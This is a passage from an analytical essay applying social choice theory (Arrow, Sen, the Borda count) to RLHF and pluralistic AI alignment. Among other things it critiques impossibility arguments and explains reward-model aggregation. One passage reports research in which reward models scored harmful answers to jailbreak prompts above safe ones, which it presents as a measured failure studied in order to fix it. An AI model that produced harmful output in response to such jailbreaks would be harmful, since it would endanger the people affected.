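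Amartya Sen turned this remark against Samuelson. If the profile could be any one of the 2,197, he argued, then Samuelson must think that a welfare function exists for each of them, and together those functions make up an aggregation rule with an unrestricted domain. Samuelson was only refusing to require consistency between the rankings this rule gives for different profiles. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005), in *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated*, agree with Sen and call the number of profiles a red herring. They think the real disagreement is over whether conditions such as IIA are reasonable, which having only one profile does not settle.

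### Impossibility within a single profile

Samuelson's objection led several economists to look for a version of Arrow's theorem that needs only one profile. Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng published one in 1976, and Parks (1976) independently published another in *An Impossibility Theorem for Fixed Preferences*. Pollak (1979) stated the result more clearly in *Bergson-Samuelson Social Welfare Functions and the Theory of Social Choice*. These theorems replace IIA with a condition called *neutrality*, which compares pairs of alternatives within a profile. If each person ranks x against y the same way they rank z against w, whether by preference or indifference, then the collective ranking must also treat the two pairs the same way. The theorems also require the profile to be diverse enough for neutrality to constrain the collective ranking.

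Feldman and Serrano (2008), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, give a very short proof for two people. Suppose Ann ranks x, y, z and Bob ranks z, x, y. Both prefer x to y, so the collective ranking puts x above y. They disagree about x and z. The collective ranking cannot make x and z level, because Ann and Bob disagree about y and z in the same way. Neutrality would make those level too, and then x would be level with y, which both of them like less. So one person must prevail on x against z. By neutrality, that person prevails on every pair about which the two disagree. (Feldman and Serrano use a slightly stronger unanimity condition to cover pairs about which one of them is indifferent.)

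With more people, the classic case is Condorcet's, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* presents as three equal groups ranking A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A rule that treats people alike and pairs of alternatives alike can use only the number of people on each side, so it must treat the three pairs in the same way. Letting the larger side win produces a cycle, and letting the smaller side win produces a cycle in the other direction, so the only ordering left is total indifference.

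Total indifference may be the right answer for such a symmetrical profile, but it conflicts with unanimity once we add A′, a slightly worse version of A, such as the same response with a spelling mistake. Every group ranks A′ immediately below A. People are divided over A′ and B exactly as they are over A and B, so A′ must also be tied with B. A is then tied with A′, even though everybody prefers A. No ordering of the four alternatives can therefore satisfy unanimity while treating all people alike and all pairs of alternatives alike.

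Unequal groups don't help much. For more than two people, Feldman and Serrano strengthen neutrality so that if x ranks above y, z must rank above w whenever everyone who prefers x to y also prefers z to w. Suppose the original raters' collective ranking puts B above A, which only the 45% want. The 45% also prefer B to C, as do the 30%, and C to A, as do the 25%, so the collective ranking must be B, C, A. Likewise, if either of the other groups prevails alone on any pair, the collective ranking must copy that group's ranking. If no group prevails alone, A, B and C must tie. That tie is the only one of the ten non-dictatorial rankings left, and adding A′ eliminates it too.

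### How diverse the one profile must be

Pollak's version of the theorem requires preferences diverse enough that every logically possible pattern of rankings over three alternatives occurs somewhere among the actual alternatives. For three people with no ties, Feldman and Serrano count 36 patterns. Parks used a similar condition and noted that it requires at least 3ⁿ alternatives for n people, which is 27 for three people and a number with nearly four billion digits for the world's population. There may well be that many possible futures, since they can differ in so many details, but nobody could check that all the patterns occur.

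Feldman and Serrano show that much less diversity is enough. Their proof requires that each group of two or more people that is decisive for every pair of alternatives can be split into two parts so that, for some three alternatives, the two parts and everyone outside the group have rankings that form the cyclic pattern. With three people and majority voting, three alternatives can provide all the required diversity.

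Idealized people could agree about every important question and still meet this condition. Suppose they all rank any future with slavery below any future without it, but disagree in the cyclic way about three designs for a public park. Neutrality then requires that whoever prevails on the park design also prevail on any more serious question that divides people in the same way.

### Samuelson's chocolates

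Samuelson thought that a condition with such consequences should be dropped. In 1977 he imagined dividing 100 chocolates between two people who each want them all. If the first person has all 100, most people would think it better to give one to the second. The first person then loses and the second gains. But the same is true of giving all 100 to the second person, so by neutrality that must be an improvement too. Samuelson wrote that one "need not be a doctrinaire egalitarian to be speechless at this requirement".

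Pollak made a similar point about juries. Under neutrality, if a group of jurors can elect Smith as foreman when the rest oppose him, the same group can convict the defendant when the rest oppose conviction.

Feldman and Serrano offer two replies. Society could call the first transfer neither better nor worse. Neutrality then makes all divisions of the chocolates equally good, which avoids the contradiction but means that giving everything to one person is as good as sharing, and that is hardly less strange. They also point out that majority voting is neutral, as is any procedure that counts who prefers what without weighing how strongly. This shows that neutrality is common in voting, but not that it belongs in a judgement about which future is better.

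Using only people's rankings does not require neutrality. Kemp and Ng claimed that it does, but Fleurbaey and Mongin show that this is wrong. A ranking contains more than a list of separate pairwise preferences. In an example from the economist David Mayston, one person ranks x, z, w, y and another ranks w, y, x, z. The first prefers x to y and z to w, and the second has the opposite preference about both pairs, so neutrality requires the same result for each pair. But if x and y are collectively level, w must rank above z, because both people prefer w to y and x to z. Mayston thought this was sensible. For the first person, z and w both lie between x and y, so choosing between them is a smaller matter than choosing between x and y, while for the second person it is a larger one. The rankings therefore give some indication of how much each pair matters to each person, but neutrality rules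 out using it.

Fleurbaey and Mongin also turn a sketch of Samuelson's into a working welfare function that has no dictator and uses only rankings. It starts with a reference bundle, such as ten loaves and ten bottles of wine. For each person, it finds the fraction of that bundle they consider exactly as good as what they have, and it scores a distribution by the smallest fraction. If Ann's share is worth 40% of the bundle to her and Bob's is worth 70% to him, the score is 40%. A distribution with figures of 50% and 55% ranks higher because it scores 50%. This function violates neutrality, and it violates IIA if applied to several profiles, because its comparison of two distributions depends on how people rank their shares against fractions of the reference bundle.

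### Whether neutrality suits idealized values

Applying this dispute to idealized values takes further reasoning, because nobody in it was writing about them. In the chocolates example, the two people care only about their own chocolates, and the concern for fairness comes from an outside observer. Idealized orderings should already include each person's views about fairness, so the example loses some of its force. The person with 100 chocolates might, on reflection, prefer to give some away. Both people would then favour the first transfer, and neutrality would require the same verdict only on other changes they both favour.

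Pollak's objection is harder to answer this way. Suppose that after full reflection 60% of people prefer one anthem to another, and the same 60% want to take the vote away from the other 40%. A neutral rule that gives the majority its anthem must also let it disenfranchise the minority. Each person's ordering may take full account of what is at stake, but a neutral rule must still ignore the stakes when settling their disagreement. Yudkowsky's proposal is not neutral, since it would require less agreement to block an outcome than to bring one about. *Social Choice Theory* gives the parallel of a jury that needs a supermajority to convict, which treats the two verdicts differently in a way that the presumption of innocence can justify.

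Samuelson therefore has the better case against requiring neutrality, and the single-profile theorems do not show that aggregating idealized orderings is impossible. His case also weakens Arrow's original theorem. Sen observed that the first half of the standard proof, which extends a group's power from one pair of alternatives to all pairs, in effect derives neutrality from the other conditions. Anyone who rejects neutrality must therefore reject one of those conditions, and IIA is the obvious candidate. In *Individual and Social Welfare* (2021), Pearce calls imposing IIA on ethical aggregation "an unfortunate idea". Arrow himself wrote in 1967 that the condition was stricter than desirable.

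The drawback of giving up neutrality is that somebody must decide which features of the alternatives count. For an AI system, the designers would probably decide, and Yudkowsky wanted to limit their influence over the outcome. Samuelson's welfare function has the same problem, because somebody must choose the reference bundle. For whole futures, the equivalent of that bundle would be a graded series of reference futures that everyone ranks in the same order, and idealized people may not agree on one.

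Rules that ignore content can violate neutrality too, but they are sensitive to how someone draws up the list of alternatives. With the three equal groups, A, B and C tie under the Borda count. If A′, a worse copy of A, is added, then for every three people, one from each group, A gets 6 points, C gets 5, B gets 4 and A′ gets 3, so the addition moves A into first place. An AI system could describe possible futures in more or less detail, and the number of near-copies on its list would be largely arbitrary.

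### Choosing the rule in advance

The fixed-profile objection also assumes that a designer can treat the idealized profile as given. Arrow considered many profiles because someone has to choose the rule before learning what people want. That reason applies to idealized values too, although he didn't discuss that case. Different idealization procedures would also yield different profiles, since one might extrapolate each person alone and another might let people influence one another. Designers may have to choose the rule before they settle on a procedure. The *Arrow's Theorem* article adds two reasons for considering many profiles even when people's preferences are known. The first is Serge Kolm's suggestion that preferences people might have had are relevant to justifying a procedure. The second is that checking how much input errors affect the result requires a rule that handles a range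 of inputs.

These reasons support a wide domain, but a wide domain alone does not produce an impossibility. The Borda count gives an ordering for every profile, so designers could adopt it in advance. The argument also needs a reason to require IIA across the profiles that idealization might produce.

The best available reason for IIA is that it limits the damage from mistakes. Suppose one procedure gives the raters' original profile, and another gives the same profile except that the 45% rank C, B, A. The Borda scores change from B 120, C 95, A 85 to C 140, A 85, B 75. A now beats B, although every person ranks A against B the same way in both profiles. If the second procedure is wrong only about C, that mistake has still changed the collective ranking of A and B. IIA prevents this. But by Mayston's reasoning, where the 45% place C is also evidence about how much the choice between A and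 B matters to them. Protection from errors therefore counts in favour of IIA, but it must be weighed against the information lost and is not enough to make IIA a requirement.

If designers require IIA, complete variety over some three futures is enough for Arrow's proof to show that one person has power over those three, even if everyone agrees about all the others. If the rule must also treat people alike, much less variety is enough for an impossibility. With three equal-sized groups, each with one shared ordering, 13 profiles suffice, ignoring which group holds which ordering. In the first, the cyclic profile, each group holds a different one of the orderings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. In six others, two groups share one of these orderings and the third group holds another. The last six have the same two-to-one split, but with the orderings A, C, B; C, B, A; and B, A, C.

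In the cyclic profile, a collective ordering must rank some option at least as high as another that two of the three groups prefer to it. Suppose it ranks A at least as high as C, although only one group prefers A. Now let that group rank A, C, B while the others rank C, B, A. By IIA, A still ranks at least as high as C. Everyone prefers C to B, so C must rank above B, and therefore A must too, although only one group prefers A to B. Four more steps of this kind show that a single group's preference must also prevail for A over C, for B over A and for C over B. In the cyclic profile, one group holds each of these preferences against the other two, so the collective ranking puts B above A, A above C and C above B, which is a cycle. The same argument works if the first pair is a different one.

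D'Antoni (2024), in *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow*, proves the general theorem similarly, by showing that every non-dictatorial rule has a profile that generates a contradiction and that a straightforward procedure can find it. Designers could use such a procedure to find that profile for a rule they favour, and then ask whether idealization might produce it. Majority voting fails on only one of the 13 profiles above, the cyclic one. In each of the other twelve, two of the three groups share an ordering, and majority voting returns it.

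## Sen's liberal paradox and the claim that no single policy satisfies everyone

Giving up IIA avoids Arrow's theorem, but not Amartya Sen's theorem about personal freedom. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) starts from the complaint that majority voting is illiberal. If you want pink walls and most of your community would rather you had white ones, a liberal thinks you should have pink. Sen proved that protecting even a tiny amount of this freedom can conflict with preferences that everyone shares, as well as with majority rule.

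### One book and two readers

Sen's three conditions are unrestricted domain, unanimity and *minimal liberalism*. Unanimity means that the rule never chooses an alternative when everyone prefers another available one. Minimal liberalism requires that at least two people each have a pair of alternatives that they alone decide between. If a person's pair is x and y and they prefer x, the rule may not choose y while x is available. The two alternatives are meant to differ only in something private to that person, such as the colour of their walls.

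Sen's example has two men, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude most wants nobody to read the book, but he would rather read it himself than expose Lewd to it. Lewd most wants Prude to read it, but he would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. Prude has the right to decide between reading it himself and nobody reading it, so his right rules out "Prude reads it". Lewd has the same right over his own reading, so his right rules out "nobody reads it". Both prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so unanimity rules out "Lewd reads it", and no option remains.

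The same argument works for any two private pairs. Suppose one person decides between x and y, another decides between z and w, and all four alternatives are different. Let the first person rank them w, x, y, z and the second y, z, w, x, and let everyone else also prefer w to x and y to z. The first person's right rules out y, the second's rules out w, and unanimity rules out x and z.

This proof does not need IIA because it never compares two profiles, although minimal liberalism contains something similar, since the collective verdict on a private pair depends only on how one person ranks that pair. The proof also does not need a transitive collective ranking, because it never infers one comparison from two others. It requires only that the rule can always choose something. For example, a collective ranking that put x above y but made both level with z would not be transitive, but x could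 still be chosen. Sen's theorem shows that no rule satisfying Sen's other conditions can always meet even this weaker requirement.

The objection that humanity has only one set of idealized orderings has less force against Sen's result than against Arrow's, because Sen's conflict arises within a single set if it contains Prude and Lewd's pattern. Comparing how strongly people feel would not resolve the conflict. In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) argued that your claim to decide about your own life rests on the choice being personal, not on your caring about it more than your neighbours do.

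Sugden (1985), in *Liberty, Preference, and Choice*, is one of several critics, including the philosopher Robert Nozick, who think Sen misdescribed liberty. On Nozick's view, a right lets a person settle some feature of the world and does not rank outcomes. Social choice deals with whatever remains. If Prude leaves the book alone and Lewd reads it, this violates nobody's rights. Sen accepted that liberty includes being in charge of a choice and that his formulation had omitted this. But he denied that this removes the conflict, because the two men, by exercising their rights, still arrive at an outcome that both like less than another one.

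### Mishra's example of a political party

Mishra applies the theorem to two raters and three things a chatbot might say about a political party, X. Output 1 calls X fascist, output 2 denies it, and output 3 says X has a complicated agenda and fits neither description. Rater A dislikes X but would rather stay neutral than reveal it, and ranks the outputs 3, 1, 2. Rater B ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra argues that liberal values put output 3 above output 1 and output 2 above output 3, and that the result is inconsistent with unanimity.

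These rankings produce no inconsistency. A and B agree only that 3 is better than 1, and the liberal verdicts are consistent with that. The chatbot can give output 2 without violating either rater's right or unanimity. Mishra's text also lets B decide both pairs, which leaves A with no protected choice, while Sen's theorem requires two people with rights.

The paradox returns if A decides between outputs 1 and 3 and B ranks the outputs 1, 2, 3. A's right then rules out output 1, B's right rules out output 3, and unanimity rules out output 2, because both raters prefer 1 to 2. This is Sen's example with new labels, but the story makes less sense because B, who was supposed to want to defend X, must now rank first the output that calls X fascist.

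A larger problem is that none of these choices is private. Sen's alternatives specify who reads the book, whereas Mishra's are answers the chatbot gives to everyone, and it is hard to see why one rater should have the final say over any of them. Mishra's other example, a student who does not want to encounter racist language from a classroom chatbot, is closer to what Sen had in mind, because a developer could prevent this for one student without changing what others see.

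Mishra concludes that democratic training cannot respect the private ethical preferences of more than one rater, and that any model trained by RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect. Sen's theorem is weaker. It shows that no rule can guarantee both unanimity and two people's rights for every possible set of preferences, but a rule can satisfy both when people's actual preferences don't make unanimity and rights conflict. When they do conflict, a developer can still respect both people's rights by overriding their unanimous preference.

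Mishra's remedy of separate models for particular groups doesn't avoid the theorem either. Suppose the book is instead an erotic story that a chatbot will write on request, and Prude and Lewd each have a model that follows his wishes about what he himself reads. Lewd's model writes the story and Prude's doesn't, although both men would have preferred that Prude's model write it and Lewd's not. That may well be the right result, but it comes from putting individual rights ahead of unanimity.

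### Responses that every group accepts

*Mission Impossible* (Habib, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, makes a broader claim that doesn't rely on rights. In its model, each cultural group judges every response in every context to be morally acceptable or unacceptable. A policy gives the probability of each response in each context, and it is *universally aligned* if it only produces responses that all the groups accept.

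They assume that each group has consistent judgements, that in some context one group accepts a response that another rejects, and that every response the policy might give is acceptable to at least one group. They intend the third assumption to exclude systems that satisfy everybody by refusing to answer. They conclude that no single policy can be aligned with all the groups.

The conclusion does not follow from the assumptions as Habib and colleagues formalize them. Suppose one group accepts only response B to the question about fasting, and another accepts B and C. The groups disagree about C, so the second assumption holds, but a chatbot that always gives B is universally aligned. The third assumption also doesn't exclude refusals if some group accepts them, as the raters who ranked A first presumably would. To reach their conclusion, Habib and colleagues need to assume that in some context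 no response is acceptable to every group. They probably meant this, since they describe the groups as "irreconcilably disjoint". But the proposition then amounts to the claim that a chatbot can't give a response everyone accepts when no such response exists.

Habib and colleagues also argue that aggregation can produce a policy misaligned with every group. Suppose there are N groups and N responses, and each group accepts only its own favourite. They say an algorithm that maximizes welfare will give each response with probability 1/N. Every group then faces some chance of a response it considers immoral, which is enough, by their definition, to make the policy misaligned with that group.

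Maximizing total welfare does not force this result. If total welfare is the number of groups whose favourite response the chatbot gives, its expected value is 1 however the policy divides its probability among the N responses. Always giving the first group's favourite therefore does as well as the even lottery, and that policy is aligned with the first group. The even lottery is the best policy only by a different standard, such as maximizing the worst-off group's chance of getting its favourite. A group might also prefer getting its favourite a third of the time to never getting it, though the definition treats the two cases alike.

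A third proposition replaces the yes-or-no judgements with scores between 0 and 1. Each group scores its favourite response at 1 and every other response at a low value, ε, and regards a policy as aligned if its expected score reaches a threshold, τ. The even lottery gives each group an expected score of ε + (1 − ε)/N, which falls as the number of groups, N, grows. If ε is 0.1 and τ is 0.4, three groups just reach the threshold, but four get only 0.325. The arithmetic is right, but assuming that each group gives a low score to everything except its favourite excludes compromises. If all four groups scored some response at 0.6, a policy that always gave that response would satisfy everyone.

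The stronger claim therefore depends on two choices, an even lottery and groups that place no value on compromise. The paper is still right that some disagreements would remain even with perfect measurement of what people think, so a developer cannot expect more data or a larger model to remove them, but this point doesn't require a theorem. The paper's practical advice is more useful than this argument. It recommends asking raters which responses they find acceptable, because a pairwise comparison forces them to pick a winner even when they would accept both responses or neither. Such data would show whether any response is acceptable to everyone, which is what the impossibility depends on.

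### Different answers for different people

An obvious reply to both papers is that a chatbot can behave differently with different people. *Scopes of Alignment* (2025) criticizes developers for giving a model a single set of values for all contexts and all time, and suggests that aligning it for a narrower setting may avoid conflicts that arise in a broader one. The chatbot could give plain instructions for fasting to the raters who want them and refuse only for the raters who want a refusal.

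*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea without requiring the developer to sort people into groups. The method trains several reward models and gives them weights that add up to 1. The set is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every two responses, the total weight of the reward models that score the first higher equals the share of people who prefer it. For the fasting question, three reward models that match the three groups' rankings, with weights of 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25, are perfectly calibrated. A single reward model has to put its whole weight on one side of each pair, so even its best ranking here, B, C, A, has an average squared error of about 0.15.

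A small set of reward models can be close to calibrated. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number needed for an average squared error of ε is at most proportional to 1/ε, regardless of the population's size. The reason is much the same as for opinion polls. If 25 people drawn at random each contributed a reward model matching their own preferences, the expected error would be at most 0.01, or a typical gap of ten percentage points or less between the models' preferences and the population's. Finding a good set is harder than proving that one exists, because a developer sees only the shares, not anyone's full ranking. Their practical method adds reward models one at a time, training each on the errors left by the earlier ones. In their experiments, the resulting sets had lower error than the best possible single reward.

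Calibration preserves how people split on each comparison, but it may not preserve the rankings they hold, because pooled comparisons do not record who holds which ranking. If half of all people rank A, B, C and the other half rank C, B, A, two equally weighted reward models that rank B, C, A and A, C, B are perfectly calibrated. Yet nobody holds either model's ranking, and neither model puts C first, although half the population does. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that many different mixtures fit the same data and do not claim to recover the true one.

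They describe three ways to use a calibrated set. The system could collect an answer from each model and either show the user all of them or distil them into a consensus statement. It could pick the model that best matches the user's declared preferences, or draw a model by lottery according to the weights. Showing several answers or matching the user avoids aggregation, because each person ends up with an answer they like, but distilling a consensus is still a form of aggregation.

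All this works best when the answer one person gets doesn't affect anyone else. But some raters want the chatbot to refuse to explain how to fast for a week, perhaps because they worry about strangers with eating disorders. If so, giving these raters a chatbot that refuses doesn't help them, because they object to the answer other people get. Halpern and colleagues allow that people may share a standard on safety even though they disagree about much else. Where they don't share one, as with fasting, somebody has to decide whether the chatbot's answer is a matter of safety or of taste, and that decision applies to all users.

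Some choices have to be the same for everyone. If an AI system can help someone make a dangerous virus, a person who wanted it to refuse cannot opt out of the resulting epidemic. An AI acting on humanity's idealized values would face the same difficulty on a larger scale, because there is only one future. Yudkowsky rejected separate wishes for much the same reason. Another position paper, *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026), opposes training a separate AI to share each group's values even where developers could do it cheaply, arguing that people's values help determine whether whole societies thrive or fail.

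### Preferences about other people's lives after reflection

If Prude cared only about his own reading, he would be indifferent between Lewd reading the book and nobody reading it, and the paradox would disappear. Sen's theorem therefore matters for idealized values only if people who have learned more and thought longer still care what others do in private.

Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting people's values to converge are also reasons to expect fewer preferences about other people's personal choices. Some of these preferences rest on factual mistakes, such as the belief that a novel will corrupt its readers, and others on disgust or spite that people would disown. Sen suggested in 1970 that people developing values that respect one another's personal choices might protect liberty better than any rule for social choice.

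Yet many preferences about other people's lives are sincere moral or religious convictions. Someone who believes that eating meat is a grave wrong to animals doesn't think a neighbour's dinner is private, just as most people don't think domestic violence is private. Someone who believes that a neighbour's soul is in danger has a stronger reason to interfere than Prude had. Learning more could even create such preferences, for instance in someone who had never thought about how farms treat pigs. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, thinks it very unlikely that any current moral theory is the whole truth, because each has strongly counterintuitive implications or leaves too much undecided. If so, people who knew all the facts might still disagree about animals or souls.

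Greater kindness wouldn't necessarily resolve the conflict. Prude wants to shield Lewd from a bad influence. If Lewd sincerely thinks the book would enrich Prude's life, then each man wishes the other well, but their rankings are unchanged. Goodwill between people with different ideas of a good life can therefore produce the preferences that lead to Sen's paradox, although Yudkowsky hoped that goodwill would make extrapolated wishes easier to combine.

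A person can, however, have such a preference and not want it to count. Prude might still wish that Lewd wouldn't read the book while believing that Lewd should decide. Sen proposed resolving the paradox by asking what priority people themselves would give to personal liberty over getting what they want. Idealized orderings suit this approach because they rank whole futures, including how decisions are made in them. If Prude and Lewd both rank a future in which each man chooses his own reading above one in which they don't, unanimity no longer conflicts with their rights.

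Even one person with such principles can resolve the conflict. Unanimity rules out "Lewd reads it" only because both men prefer that Prude read it, so if either asks for that preference to be set aside, "Lewd reads it" is allowed again. Among eight billion idealized people, somebody would very probably ask. All eight billion are also unlikely to agree about which of two strangers should read a novel. A conflict between rights and strict unanimity is therefore very unlikely for humanity as a whole.

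A conflict between rights and a large majority is much more likely, and this was Sen's original complaint. Suppose 90% of people, after full reflection, want nobody to eat meat, and the other 10% consider it their own affair. Sen's theorem takes it as given which choices are private, but the orderings alone don't settle that, and the two sides disagree about it. The designers could wait to see whether idealized people are tolerant, but on the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican view, people are not free if their freedom depends on the goodwill of others. List (2004) argues in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* that this kind of freedom also leads to a version of Sen's paradox, which is hard to escape by assuming away the preferences that cause it. Designers who share Pettit's view would have to decide for everyone which choices to protect before they know what the extrapolation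 will produce.

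## Bradley–Terry reward learning as a Borda count

Mishra wanted developers to publish their voting rule. Developers who fit a reward model in the usual way, using the Bradley–Terry model, already have one implicitly. Given enough comparisons and the freedom to assign any score to any response, the Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by their Borda scores.

A response's Borda score can be computed from pairwise votes by adding up the shares of raters who prefer it to each of the other responses. In the fasting example, the scores are 0.85 for A (0.55 + 0.30), 1.20 for B and 0.95 for C, which are the earlier totals divided by 100. A reward model fitted to these raters' comparisons will therefore rank the responses B, C, A.

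### Why the fit follows the Borda count

In their 2026 survey, Halpern and colleagues prove this from the condition that the best-fitting scores must satisfy. Assume that the developer knows exactly what share of raters, P(y, z), prefers y to z for every pair, that every pair counts equally, and that each response y may have any score r(y). Write σ(d) for the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−d)). The fit chooses the scores that minimize the loss

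L = −Σ P(y, z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)),

where the sum covers every ordered pair of different responses. Now raise r(y) slightly. The slope of log σ(d) is 1 − σ(d), so the two terms that compare y with z together change L at the rate σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z), which is the predicted share minus the actual share. At the minimum these differences must cancel out over all the other responses z, so

Σ P(y, z) = Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)).

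The left side is y's Borda score, and the right side is the Borda score the model predicts. Adding ½ to both sides, as if y had also competed against itself, makes the right side the sum of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over all responses z, including y. This sum is the same increasing function of r(y) for every y, so a higher Borda score means a higher r.

The fit matches each response's total but can get the vote share wrong for every pair of responses. For the fasting raters, the fitted scores are about −0.20 for A, 0.27 for B and −0.07 for C. These scores predict that 38% of raters prefer A to B and 47% prefer A to C, but the true figures are 55% and 30%. Each prediction is off by about 17 percentage points, even though A's total is 0.85 in both cases. Further training on these scores can magnify the error. If the starting model gives A and B equally often, and the penalty for moving away from it has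 a weight of 0.1, an ideally trained model gives B more than 100 times as often as A, although most raters prefer A to B.

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the equation in 1929 in a paper on scoring tournaments, and several later writers rediscovered it, all assuming that the results came from a Bradley–Terry model. *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009) stated the theorem in nearly its present form.

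Real reward models depart from these assumptions. Comparisons are sparse, and a reward model of restricted form cannot represent every possible assignment of scores to responses. Many developers also collect several votes on each pair and keep only the majority choice. Halpern and colleagues point out that this turns the Borda count into the Copeland rule, under which A, B and C tie.

The ranking also depends on how often each response appears in the data, because the fit weights each opponent by its frequency. If more than half of the responses drawn for comparison were refusals, C would come first, since it does best against A.

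### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) applied the theorem to RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*, as part of a broader argument about *hidden context*, which is anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. The most obvious example is the rater's identity, because developers pool everyone's comparisons. The day of the week, a lapse of attention and the instructions a rater was following can also be hidden context. A reward model gives each response only one score, so it must combine these influences, and the theorem shows that it does so by Borda count.

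Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the reward model learns to give that information a low score. Leaving it out saves the majority a moment's reading but may deprive the others of their chance to afford college. The comparisons record which response each user preferred, but not how much the choice mattered to them.

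Hidden context does less harm when it only adds noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if it shifts the value of every response by random amounts from the same well-behaved distribution, as simple carelessness might, the fitted model ranks responses by their average value. The ranking can differ from this when the disagreement depends on the response, as in the Pell Grant case.

They tested the idea on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which half the comparisons record which response was more helpful and honest, and half record which was more harmless. A model trained on both halves gets no information about which standard applied to each comparison. They then had reward models score pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into answering harmful requests. The model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful response above the safe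 one for 52.4% of the prompts. The figure was 3.7% for the model trained only on harmlessness and 25.1% for the one trained on both.

Their remedy is to fit a range of possible scores to each response, with a wide range indicating disagreement, and to judge the response by the low end of its range. In one version this cut the failures from 32.1% to 13.4% without making the model worse at judging helpfulness. But judging by the low end is another aggregation rule, and it gives great weight to whichever standard or group likes a response least.

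### When opinions of C decide between A and B

A reward model that follows the Borda count also violates IIA. The table gives the Borda scores of A, B and C for the original raters and for four variations.

| Situation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original raters | 0.85 | 1.20 | 0.95 |
| The 45% move C to last place | 1.30 | 1.20 | 0.50 |
| C is removed | 0.55 | 0.45 | – |
| Everyone ranks two copies of C just below C | 1.45 | 2.70 | 2.95 |
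| Two copies of A, with raters split evenly between versions | 1.85 | 2.10 | 2.35 |

In the second row, the 45% of raters who ranked B, C, A have read about people harmed by fasting. They now think plain instructions are worse than a refusal, so they rank B, A, C. Because A now beats C among these raters, its score rises by 0.45 and passes B's, even though no rater has changed their mind about A against B.

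Removing C also puts A ahead of B, but IIA does not cover this effect because nobody's opinion has changed. A rule could satisfy IIA on every list of alternatives and still rank A and B differently once C is removed. For example, it could use Ann's ranking when there are three alternatives and Bob's when there are two. Conversely, a developer could calculate Borda scores once from a master list and keep using them after C became unavailable. Removing C would then not affect the order of A and B, but the scores would still violate IIA.

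In a Borda count, an alternative that everyone ranks last adds one point per voter to each of the others, so it doesn't change their order. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, therefore treats a candidate who does not run as one whom every voter ranks last.

### Near-copies and the weighted loss

An election has a short list of distinct candidates, but a language model can reword the same answer indefinitely. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) credits Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig with stressing this mismatch between voting theory and RLHF.

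Near-copies can change the winner in two ways. In the fourth row of the table, slightly worse copies of C have the same effect that A′ had earlier. C gets a full point against each copy, while B gets only 0.75, so one copy would tie B and C at 1.95 and the second puts C ahead. In the last row, raters have no consistent preference between A and its copies. C gets 70% of the vote against each copy and B gets only 45%, so two copies again put C first. A chatbot that tends to refuse in many slightly different wordings could thus produce training data that favours plain instructions.

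Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, formalize the natural objection to this as a requirement. They represent each response as a point in space, with similar responses close together. A learning method is *robust to approximate clones* if, for every tolerance δ, there is some distance ε such that adding a response within ε of an existing one gives the two responses scores within δ of each other and moves no existing score by more than δ. They assume that the developer knows the true vote shares, so the new response adds no useful data. They prove that the standard Bradley–Terry fit does not meet the requirement.

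The proposed remedy weights each response by the share of the whole space that lies closer to it than to any other response on the list. The loss then multiplies each comparison by the weights of both responses. In one illustration, three responses sit at corners of a square space, with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy beside one of the 0.375 responses gives the pair a combined weight of 0.42, while the other two weights fall from 0.375 to 0.34 and from 0.25 to 0.24. The balance between different kinds of answer therefore changes little.

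Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted fit is robust to approximate clones if a small change to a response changes each rater's opinion of it only slightly. The weighted fit ranks responses by a weighted Borda score, in which beating a response counts in proportion to that response's weight. If A, B and C each start with a third of the space, and A shares its third with its two copies, B comes first again.

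Procaccia and colleagues also tried both methods on descriptions of Paris. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three kinds of rater, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. When near-copies were added to the data, artistic descriptions replaced romantic ones as the highest scoring on average under the standard fit, while the averages hardly changed under the weighted fit. They say the experiment illustrates the problem and is not evidence of how common it is.

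To use the remedy, a developer has to decide how to turn responses into points, how to measure the distance between them, and what the whole space contains. These choices depend on which differences between responses matter. A refusal that gives the number of an eating-disorder helpline is almost the same text as one that doesn't, yet a rater might think it a much better answer. Procaccia and colleagues note that other weighting schemes could work as well as theirs, and in their main experiment they simply took the space to be a cube.

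### Maskin's defence of the Borda count

Maskin, an economist at Harvard, thinks the problem is IIA, not the Borda count. Like Mayston, he treats the position of a third alternative as evidence of how much someone prefers one option to another, and he thinks a rule should be allowed to use that evidence.

The argument requires an observer who knows nothing that distinguishes one alternative from another. Suppose someone values alternatives A, B and C at 10, 6 and 1, in an order the observer does not know. If the person ranks them B, C, A, then B is worth 10 and A is worth 1, a gap of 9. The gap between B and A is only 4 if the ranking is B, A, C, and 5 if it is C, B, A. The same comparison holds for any three values, so the expected gap between two alternatives is larger when the third is ranked between them.

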